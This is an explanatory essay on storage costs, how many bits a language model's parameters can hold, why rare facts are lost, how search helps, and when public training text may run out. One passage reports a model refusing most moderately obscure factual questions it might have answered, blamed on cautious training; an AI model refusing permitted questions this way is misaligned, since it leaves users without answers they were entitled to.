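These prices are probably too high for a very large buyer. Business storage systems include controllers, software and spare capacity as well as disks. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2022–2026* puts the world's installed storage in 2021 at 7.9 zettabytes and its cost at $370 billion, or less than 5 cents a gigabyte. At that price, the video would cost $2 billion to $4 billion and the text about $600,000.

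### Data that nobody keeps

IDC's latest public figure for world storage capacity is 7.9 zettabytes for 2021, up 18% from 6.7 zettabytes in 2020. IDC had forecast 11.7 zettabytes for 2023 in its first study of this kind, according to I-Connect007's *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019). If capacity had kept growing by 18% a year, it would have reached about 11 zettabytes in 2023 and 15 in 2025.

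Growth may have been slower than that. In IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025), research manager Adam Wright says that data generation is accelerating while storage is expanding with "uncertainty and restraint".

The estimated 15 zettabytes of storage could hold about 7% of the 218 zettabytes of data that people and machines created or copied in 2025. About a tenth of that data, roughly 22 zettabytes, was original rather than copied, and even that exceeded the total capacity of all the world's disks, tapes and memory cards.

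People and companies therefore discard most data soon after creating it. In 2020, they kept less than 2%. If the same was true in 2025, at most about 4 zettabytes of that year's data survived. Much of the rest is data such as video streams, which devices delete after playing, and camera footage that newer recordings overwrite.

Ten years of online video is much smaller, at 50 to 85 exabytes, and would take up about 1% of the storage that existed in 2021. Much of it is already on disk, because video sites keep their users' uploads.

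### Rising prices

The price of external storage systems for businesses rose by about a third in 2026, from about $0.29 a gigabyte in the first quarter to $0.39 in the second. Spending on them reached $10.3 billion in the second quarter, a third more than a year earlier, but IDC expects the total capacity shipped in 2026 to fall.

IDC analysts Yezhkova and Seminara (2026) report that customers bought less capacity while paying more, whether their systems used flash memory, hard disks or both. Some customers also bought early because they expected further price increases, which added to demand. Seminara and Fernandez (2026) expect the pressure on prices to last through 2027, until new factories start to increase the supply of memory chips.

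The price rise adds only about $1.2 million to the cost of storing all the text on the web. At $0.39 a gigabyte, the $10.3 billion that businesses spent in the second quarter bought about 26 exabytes, so roughly every hour the industry ships enough capacity to store a copy of that text. At that rate, ten years of online video would take up six to a little over nine months of shipments, and the price rise adds $5 billion to $8.5 billion to the cost of storing it.

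A large AI data centre could therefore store everything people have written, if someone had digitised it and the company could obtain it. Storing the world's online video as well would require a major construction project of its own. No data centre could keep all the data that cameras, sensors and computers now produce, because all the world's storage could not hold a single year of it.

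## How much can a model's parameters hold?

A few hundred hard disks could store all the text on the web, but absorbing that text is much harder. A model has to fit whatever it retains into its parameters, and experiments suggest that each parameter can hold only about 2 to 4 bits.

### Prediction as compression

A program that predicts text well can also compress it. Shannon worked out the principle in 1948. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested it on large language models in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), using a method called arithmetic coding.

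The coding program starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program divides the interval into segments whose lengths are proportional to those probabilities. It keeps the segment for the token that comes next in the text, then divides that segment in the same way for the token after it. At the end of the text, it writes a short binary number that identifies the final segment. Predictable text leaves a long segment, which needs only a few digits. To recover the text, someone runs the same model and checks at each step which segment contains the number.

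A token that the model gave probability p compresses to −log₂ p bits. This is the training error in different units, so training a model to predict text better also makes it better at compressing text.

Delétang and colleagues compressed a billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The common program gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its original size. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%, or about 0.71 bits for each 8-bit byte of text, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.3%, or about 0.66 bits.

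Newer measurements are similar. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives fitted limits of 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character for four open models on web text. For one of them, the limit was 0.69 on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry, which is harder to predict. An English character normally takes one byte, so 0.7 bits per byte is still a fair figure for a strong model on ordinary prose.

This compression is lossless, but recovering the text requires both the compressed file and the model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, 14 times as much as the Wikipedia text that Delétang and colleagues compressed with it. Using a model this way saves space only when there is far more text to compress than that.

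The compressed file contains the details that the model failed to predict. Developers do not make such a file when they train a chatbot, so those details are lost. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) therefore describe training as lossy compression, in which a model keeps only the information that helps it predict. They found that they could predict a model's scores on a wide range of tests from how close it comes to the best possible compression of this kind.

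### Invented biographies

To measure how much a model has retained, researchers need to know how much information its training text contained. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) therefore used biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote a short biography from these facts. A university picked at random from 300 contains log₂ 300, or 8.2, bits of information, and all the facts about one person except the name come to 47.6 bits. In a set of 10 million people, each name adds about 4 bits, so the whole set contains about 516 million bits.

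Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on these biographies. They added up each model's errors on the tokens that carried facts, ignoring stock phrases, and calculated how many bits the model must have stored to predict that well. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best models held between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models held about 1 bit.

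They call each appearance of a fact an exposure, whatever the wording, so one pass through a training set can include many exposures to it. They estimate that one pass through Common Crawl might include a million exposures to the fact that Washington is the capital of the United States. The date the parish bell cracked would appear once, if at all.

A model's design made little difference to how much it could store. At 1,000 exposures, several common designs came close to 2 bits per parameter, even after Allen-Zhu and Li removed every layer of one type. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a design that runs each token through the same layers several times. Models with this design were better at combining facts but still held about 2 bits per parameter.

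Mixture-of-experts models also held nearly as much as ordinary ones. With 32 experts, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3, although the model used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Capacity therefore depends mainly on total parameters, not on those active at a time. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily compressed small models, tentatively reaches the same conclusion about total parameters.

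Reducing parameter precision from 16 bits to 8 after training had almost no effect on capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model trained from the start to work at 4 bits might lose less.

Irrelevant text did more damage. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text, and models that saw each biography 100 times retained a twentieth as much about the people as they did without the junk. Even after seeing each biography 1,000 times, they retained less than models that had seen each one 100 times with no junk. Adding the same marker to the start of every biography, much as a web address identifies a reliable site, cut the 20-fold loss to 2-fold.

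### Memorisation and generalisation

With ordinary text, it is hard to tell what a model has memorised from what it has worked out. A model that completes "17 plus 25 is" with 42 may have seen that exact sum or learned to add. Morris and colleagues, in *How much can language models memorize?* (2025), separate the two. They define unintended memorisation as the information a model contains about a particular dataset, such as the fact that a parish bell cracked in 1814. Generalisation is the information it contains about the process that produced the data, such as how to add.

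To rule out generalisation, Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They measured how many bits each model saved compared with giving every token the same probability. As they trained on larger sets of strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised this only slightly, so most of the extra digits held no extra data.

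Models trained on ordinary text memorised more as the dataset grew, until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, their memorisation of the particular dataset declined and they began to generalise, because a rule that helps with many sentences takes up less room than the sentences themselves.

The largest models are far past that point. The 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro contain about 92 trillion bits of information, at 0.7 bits per byte. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it could hold 3.2 trillion bits at 2 bits per parameter, or 5.8 trillion at 3.6. Its training text therefore contained 16 to 29 times as much information as the model could have memorised.

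However, a model can generalise before it is full. Song and Ye trained small models on a form of division that follows a fixed rule in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). Some learned the rule immediately, even though they had ample room to memorise all the examples. Song and Ye suggest the outcome depends partly on whether a model can learn the rule faster than it can memorise the answers.

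They also adapted the random-data method to their two-layer models and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter, about a fifth of what Morris and colleagues found. The time to memorise random answers rose steeply as the models filled up. By their fitted formula, a model needs about 37 passes through a dataset that takes up a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 passes through one that takes up half.

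*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also uses random strings, but to measure the capacity of adapters, the small sets of extra parameters that developers attach to a finished model. It reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per parameter for adapters on one model.

### Real facts and better training

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how many real facts, such as a company's founding date, a model could learn while still recalling at least 95% of them exactly. For a fixed number of passes through the training data, the number of facts grew in proportion to the size of the model. The paper extrapolated from this trend to estimate that memorising all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes.

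That works out at roughly 67 parameters per fact. Kimi K3 already has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a model of the required size is now feasible. However, the estimate is based on 100 training passes, and facts usually get far fewer. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts to the required accuracy. Capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes, so a fully trained model might need fewer parameters than Lu and colleagues estimated.

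They also found that models wasted space. Storing who runs a company and which company that person runs took as much space as storing two unrelated facts. Models did save space when the facts were about the same company and closely related, such as its type and the code for that type.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that poor training settings explain part of this waste. The transformer is the design behind nearly all large language models. They generated sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts and searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a set. They tuned the training settings extensively and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. With this tuning, reversible facts needed a smaller model than unrelated ones, but the advantage disappeared when they tuned only two settings.

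At first sight, their main result suggests that capacity is enormous. The width a transformer needed, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For the larger sets of facts, each doubling added about 2 to the width. The largest set needed a width of about 19, which gives only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers.

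But 99% of the parameters were in the embedding table, which had a row for each of the 16,640 people, places or things in that set. The 49,920 facts amount to about 700,000 bits, and the whole model had about 321,000 parameters, which makes 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report between 2.04 and 2.19 for their six largest sets. Much longer training and better tuning gave almost the same figure as the invented biographies did.

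*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorise N items with a number of parameters that grows only as the square root of N, apart from logarithmic factors. A million items would then need something like a thousand parameters, but each would have to be about a thousand bits long, so the total number of bits would still grow in proportion to N. Real models use parameters of 4 to 32 bits, so they cannot memorise items with so few parameters.

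### Parameters for books and the web

These figures allow a rough estimate of how large a model would have to be to hold text word for word:

parameters = bytes of text × 0.7 ÷ bits per parameter

The 65 terabytes of text in the world's books come to about 4.6 × 10¹³ bits at 0.7 bits per byte. Storing them would take 13 trillion parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 23 trillion at 2 bits. The indexed web has about 31 times as much text. The compute figures in the table are calculated with the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, for a single pass through the text by a model that holds 3.6 bits per parameter and uses all its parameters for every token.

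| Text | Information | Parameters at 3.6 bits | Parameters at 2 bits | Compute for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All books, to 2010 | 4.6 × 10¹³ bits | 13 trillion | 23 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Indexed web | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 400 trillion | 700 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

A model that could hold all the books would need about five to eight times as many parameters as Kimi K3. Training it on the books once would take about 1.3 times the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra, the largest known training run. One training pass over the indexed web would take about 1,300 times Astra's compute, or about 40 years on Colossus 2 at a third of its rated speed.

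The size of the web is the largest uncertainty in this estimate. Across the 95% interval for the size of the indexed web, the estimate ranges from 100 trillion to 2,900 trillion parameters. Using 0.84 bits per byte instead of 0.7 would raise it by only a fifth. Excluding duplicate pages would lower it.

A mixture-of-experts model would need much less compute. Kimi K3 uses about one in 27 of its parameters for each token. If a model with 400 trillion parameters used the same share and lost no capacity, one pass through the web would take about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 50 times the largest known training run. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test models that used such a small share of their parameters.

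One pass through the data would not be enough to fill the model, though. The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits come from models that had seen the same information many times. Popular facts recur across the web, but most sentences appear only once or a few times, so memorising them exactly would take many passes. At 2 bits per parameter and 1,000 passes, memorising the indexed web would take about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, more than two million times the largest known training run.

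If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would reach 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in about four and a half years and 2 × 10³³ in about nine. Limits on power and training time make that rate hard to sustain.

### Why developers do not want an exact copy

A model is a poor way to store an exact copy of anything. Compressed to 0.7 bits per byte, the text of the indexed web would take up about 180 terabytes and fit on six 30-terabyte disks, along with the model needed to decompress it. A model with 400 trillion parameters would take up 400 terabytes even at one byte per parameter. The compressed file is smaller, costs far less to make and reproduces every word.

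Developers train models to handle text they have never seen. Memorising exact wording rarely helps with that, and it uses capacity that could hold facts or general rules. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when each invented person had only one biography, in fixed wording, models used some of their capacity on sentence structure.

The facts in a text also take fewer bits to store than its words. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold. Compressed to 0.7 bits per byte, the words would take up about 72 billion bits, five times as much.

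If all the world's books held knowledge at the same rate, their 13 trillion words would contain less than 9 trillion bits. That would fit in about 4.4 trillion parameters, only 1.6 times as many as Kimi K3 has. But Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure the knowledge in Wikipedia or textbooks, and neither is typical of books in general. Books also repeat one another, which would lower the total. The knowledge in a novel or a legal argument, however, is hard to express as a list of facts.

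### From small models to large ones

All the capacity experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. The largest had 500 million parameters in the studies by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Lu and colleagues, and 1.5 billion in the study by Morris and colleagues. The estimate for the indexed web assumes that the same rate holds for a model at least 250,000 times as large as any of these.

Large models also learn under very different conditions. In the experiments, researchers trained models mostly on the information they meant to measure and repeated it many times. A commercial model's training data contains many facts only a few times, mixed with advertisements, computer code and repeated web pages. The results for junk text suggest that such a model would hold far less than 2 bits of useful information per parameter, but developers choose and label their data, which should recover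 some of the loss.

Training settings add to the uncertainty. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only two settings, the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table grew faster than the number of facts. Poor settings can therefore make a model's capacity look smaller than it is, as can stopping training too early.

Better training methods could raise the rate, but a 16-bit parameter has only 65,536 possible values, so it cannot hold more than 16 bits. Even with perfect training, a model would need about 90 trillion such parameters to hold the text of the indexed web, more than 30 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

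Tests on full-sized models provide some evidence that models with more parameters store more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters and found that factual recall rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The tests counted correct answers rather than bits, so they do not show whether a trillion-parameter model still holds 2 bits per parameter.

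## Which facts do models lose, and can looking them up make good the loss?

Models mostly lose the facts that few documents mention. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) by testing models on thousands of trivia questions and counting the training documents that named both the subject and the answer of each question. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that name both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% right when 10 documents named both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

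The counts are rough. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. To test directly whether having fewer relevant documents lowers accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large set of web pages, then trained another without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already done badly on those.

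They think adding more web text of the same kind would not help much, because the same facts were common or rare in all five training sets they compared, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

Accuracy on rare facts rose only slowly with model size. From the trend in the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over 350,000 times as many as Kimi K3 has, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. The 10¹⁸ estimate is probably too high for current training methods, because developers in 2022 trained their largest models on hundreds of billions of tokens, and most facts will appear many more times in a training set of 33 trillion.

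### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test of factual recall covers much newer models. It has 1,400 questions about facts such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist, divided into seven tiers of 200. Li sorted the questions using six models in order, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six models answered correctly.

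Across the 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added 15.9 percentage points to the average score. At that rate, adding about 16 points to the score of a 100-billion-parameter model requires 900 billion more parameters, and adding the next 16 requires another 9 trillion.

Newer models recalled hardly any more facts than older models of the same size, but they reasoned much better. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), so the true gain could be zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that require reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month.

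The best models correctly answered roughly 22 to 28% of the questions in the most obscure tier. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since wrong answers weren't penalised, and Li found nine questions that were too easy for the tier.

Refusals, by contrast, lower scores, because the scoring treats "I don't know" as ignorance even if the model could have answered. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Overall, the newer model scored 51.1% and the older one 72.6%. Li thinks most of the gap comes from training the newer model to be cautious, although nobody outside Anthropic can check which facts that model still stores.

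Li also used the trend to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), two users of the forum LessWrong, found serious problems with the first version of these estimates. They judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Contrary to the paper's description, Li's code also rounded negative tier scores up to zero, which inflated small models' scores. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

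Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, so the model's size remains very uncertain. The finding that newer models recall no more facts than older models of the same size held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried.

Even for a famous subject, models recall some facts less reliably than others. Thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but few give its opening date. For the best-known places and institutions in the test, models got names right 73% of the time and founding years 47%. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Models are also less likely to recognise people who share a name with others. At similar citation counts, they recognised about 23% of researchers with common East Asian surnames, against 45% of researchers with unusual names.

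### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references, and an automatic checker compared each one with online catalogues. Each reference received a quality score between 0 and 1 for accuracy and relevance.

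For 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Quality stays near zero for small models on rare topics, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 1. By this formula, a topic with a tenth as many works needs a model about twice as large for the same quality.

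The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60). Model size accounts for 42 percentage points of that and the topic for 18. Differences in training probably explain much of the rest, since models of the same size sometimes scored very differently. The number of works on a topic is only a stand-in for how often it appears in the training text. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the checker, but the others tested it against human reviewers and found it never passed a fake reference.

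Small models failed by repeating references. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same 1971 book with different years. Larger models correctly cited lesser-known papers. The papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cited correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

Even DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, though their published formula gives about 33 trillion. Either figure is more than 20 times the size of V4-Pro.

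### Why each slice of rare facts costs more

In the experiments that measured bits per parameter, researchers showed the model every fact equally often, and the number of facts it could hold grew in proportion to its size. Facts in ordinary text are far from equally common. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the fact in position k on a list from most to least common has a frequency proportional to

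1 ÷ kᵃ

Smith and colleagues measured the exponent a at 1.23 for 65,026 scholarly concepts. An item ten times further down such a list is therefore about 17 times rarer (10^1.23).

In their account, this matters because a model has far more facts to store than separate places to put them. The facts overlap, so recalling one also picks up faint traces of others, which act as noise. The more often a fact is mentioned, the stronger its signal and the more it stands out from the noise. A larger model has more room to spread facts out, but the noise falls only with the square root of that room.

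Suppose the signal is proportional to the number of mentions and the room to the number of parameters. To recall ten times as many facts, a model has to pick up signals 17 times weaker. The noise must then fall 17-fold, which takes about 290 (17²) times as many parameters. The table gives other cases, all relative to a starting model.

| Facts recalled | Mentions of the rarest fact recalled | Parameters |
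|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1/17 | 290 |
| 100 | 1/290 | 83,000 |

Smith and colleagues offer this reasoning to motivate their formula, not to prove it, and the exact numbers depend on both assumptions. If the usable room grows more slowly than the number of parameters, as one measurement they cite suggests, a model needs even more parameters for rare facts. It needs fewer if the signal grows more slowly than the number of mentions.

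Others have found a similar pattern. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, concludes that larger models perform better on average but still fail persistently on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. The cracked parish bell is an example of very rare knowledge.

### Stored but out of reach

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears and asked it to supply the missing name, date or place. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions without the article.

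OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering immediately. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed, but it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

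The storage test may overstate how much models have stored, because the preceding text, typically about 100 words, could help a model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could guess. Wikipedia is also an easy case, since many websites repeat its content. The best models got little more than a quarter of Li's most obscure questions right, and that result is probably a better guide to the rest of the record.

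Models recalled more facts when they could "think", or write out intermediate steps, before answering. In models designed to think, this recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall immediately, and only 5 to 20% of those they had not stored. Li likewise found that thinking helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with those in the most obscure tier.

Models can recall some facts only when the question is asked in one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

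They then trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". It named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but gave the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Using larger models or adding paraphrases to the training data made no difference. Training had rewarded the model only for predicting the name after the description.

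The problem is much milder in newer models but has not gone away. Calderon and colleagues found it in 12 of the 13 models they tested. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. Thinking before answering reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the others, so the models could recognise answers they could not produce. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and companies have released stronger ones since.

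Developers can also try to fix the problem during training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which doubles the number of tokens. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model and raised its success rate on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

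Such remedies may take up extra room in the model. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied two training methods that reduce the curse and found signs that the models stored each direction of a fact as a separate entry. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' earlier finding that a fact and its reverse take up as much space as two unrelated facts.

### Looking facts up

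Looking a fact up avoids most of these problems, because a single stored copy is enough. It also removes the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reverse a statement when the statement was in the text it was reading. If a search for Mary Lee Pfeiffer returns a page that lists her as Tom Cruise's mother, the model can name her son.

Early systems searched once for each question, usually in Wikipedia. Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested this approach on 14,000 questions in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). Without searching, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects right, and a late version of GPT-3 got 19%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3's score when it could read one retrieved paragraph. Current models can write their own search queries and search again after reading the results.

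Kandpal and colleagues also found that retrieval helped most with rare facts. They used a standard search method that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the question, and gave the models the top three. With these paragraphs, the models did better at every level of rarity and no longer did especially badly on rare facts.

More recent models also do well with search. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored 15 models on separate tests of factual accuracy. In one test, models must answer 2,104 difficult questions from memory, all of which have answers in Wikipedia. In another, they must use a search tool. A third checks whether a long answer sticks to a document the model has been given. The table shows the percentage of accurate answers for six models.

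| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

The tests use different questions, so the difference between two columns is not an exact measure of how much search helps. But the models' scores vary far less when they can search: the 15 scores range from 15.8% to 76.4% from memory, and from 60.0% to 83.8% with search. GPT-5 mini, one of the worst at answering from memory, comes within 10 points of GPT-5 on the search test. A company that can give its model a good search tool therefore has less reason to use parameters to store rare facts.

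### Where lookup fails

Even the best of these models got about one search question in six wrong. A system can fail because its search misses the right page. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the correct Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy on rare facts rose greatly. In practice, a search engine has to find that paragraph first, and theirs was slightly worse at finding facts that few documents mention, which are the ones models most need to look up.

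A model can also find the right page and still get the answer wrong. No model scored above 74.2% on the supplied-document test in the table, which measures how accurately models answer from text they are given.

Retrieved text can even cause a model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly from memory. Mallen and colleagues found that this sometimes happened with large models on popular subjects. When they had the models search only for obscure subjects, accuracy rose and the cost of using GPT-3 halved.

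Sources may be out of date or disagree. When Li checked facts from Wikidata against other web pages, only 25% of the entries for company headquarters passed. Entries often failed because the company had moved. In other cases, sources give different answers that are both correct. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the University of Oxford received its royal charter in 1248, but there is evidence of teaching there in 1096. A model that finds both dates has to infer what the user means by "founded".

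Lookup is also limited by how much a model can read at once. A model that accepts a million tokens can read about one part in 510 million of the indexed web at a time, so it depends on the search to find the right text. Reading the whole indexed web for each question would be impractical. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, V4-Pro would need about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to read it once, which is about five times the compute DeepSeek used to train the model.

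Lookup works worst when the answer is spread across many documents. Suppose someone asks how many English churches lost a bell in the frost of 1814. No single page gives the total, so a system would have to read perhaps 10,000 parish histories. At 50,000 words each, these would total 625 million tokens, more than 600 times what the model can read at once. It could read them in batches and keep notes, but a mistake in only 1% of the books would put 100 errors into the count.

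Absorbed knowledge is more useful for questions about general patterns, such as why bells crack in cold weather. A model can answer those from what thousands of texts have in common, without looking any of them up. Calderon and colleagues argue that models will still need absorbed knowledge even when they can search, because it lets them answer quickly and fluently and connect ideas from different contexts.

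## When will AI companies run out of public text?

A model can learn only from the data its developer trains it on, and so far that has mostly been public text from the web. In a 2024 paper for Epoch AI, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much usable public text exists and how fast training sets are growing, to forecast when a single training run would use all of that text. Their median estimate was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

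### The supply

The forecast starts from the 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. Much of that text is too poor to be worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from two earlier experiments with filtered web pages, with 95% confidence, that developers can use 10% to 40% of the text without making their models noticeably worse. That leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens.

The researchers then raised the estimate, because a model can learn more from a text by reading it several times. Earlier research suggested that repeated passes could help as much as having 3 to 15 times more text. The researchers capped the benefit at fivefold because reaching 15-fold would take a wasteful number of passes.

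After both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Middle values for the two adjustments give the same figure. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and a threefold benefit from repetition raises that to 300 trillion.

Using the whole effective stock would therefore mean training a model several times on only about a fifth of the indexed web. Companies will have run out of public text, in Epoch AI's sense, when the remaining text is not worth training on, even though most of the web's text will still be unused.

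Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, several times the cost of the largest data centre.

### The demand

To project demand, the researchers fitted a trend to the training sets of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Sizes had grown about 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 3.0. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Four more years of growth at that rate would give

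15 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 500 trillion tokens

in 2028, well above the effective stock. The researchers themselves started from 10 trillion tokens, which they considered typical of the largest training sets at the time. That would grow to about 330 trillion.

Training sets grew this fast because computing power did, and that may not last. The researchers therefore made another projection from compute alone. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N = D ÷ 20, so the rule C = 6 × N × D becomes C = 6D² ÷ 20, which gives

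D = √(20C ÷ 6)

The amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, training sets grow 2.2-fold a year, which is close to the historical trend. The projection based on compute therefore agrees with the one based on the historical trend until about 2030, when limits on chips, power and money start to slow the growth of compute. The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight.

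In the median forecast, the largest training set matches the effective stock of public text in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens. Compute-optimal training on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

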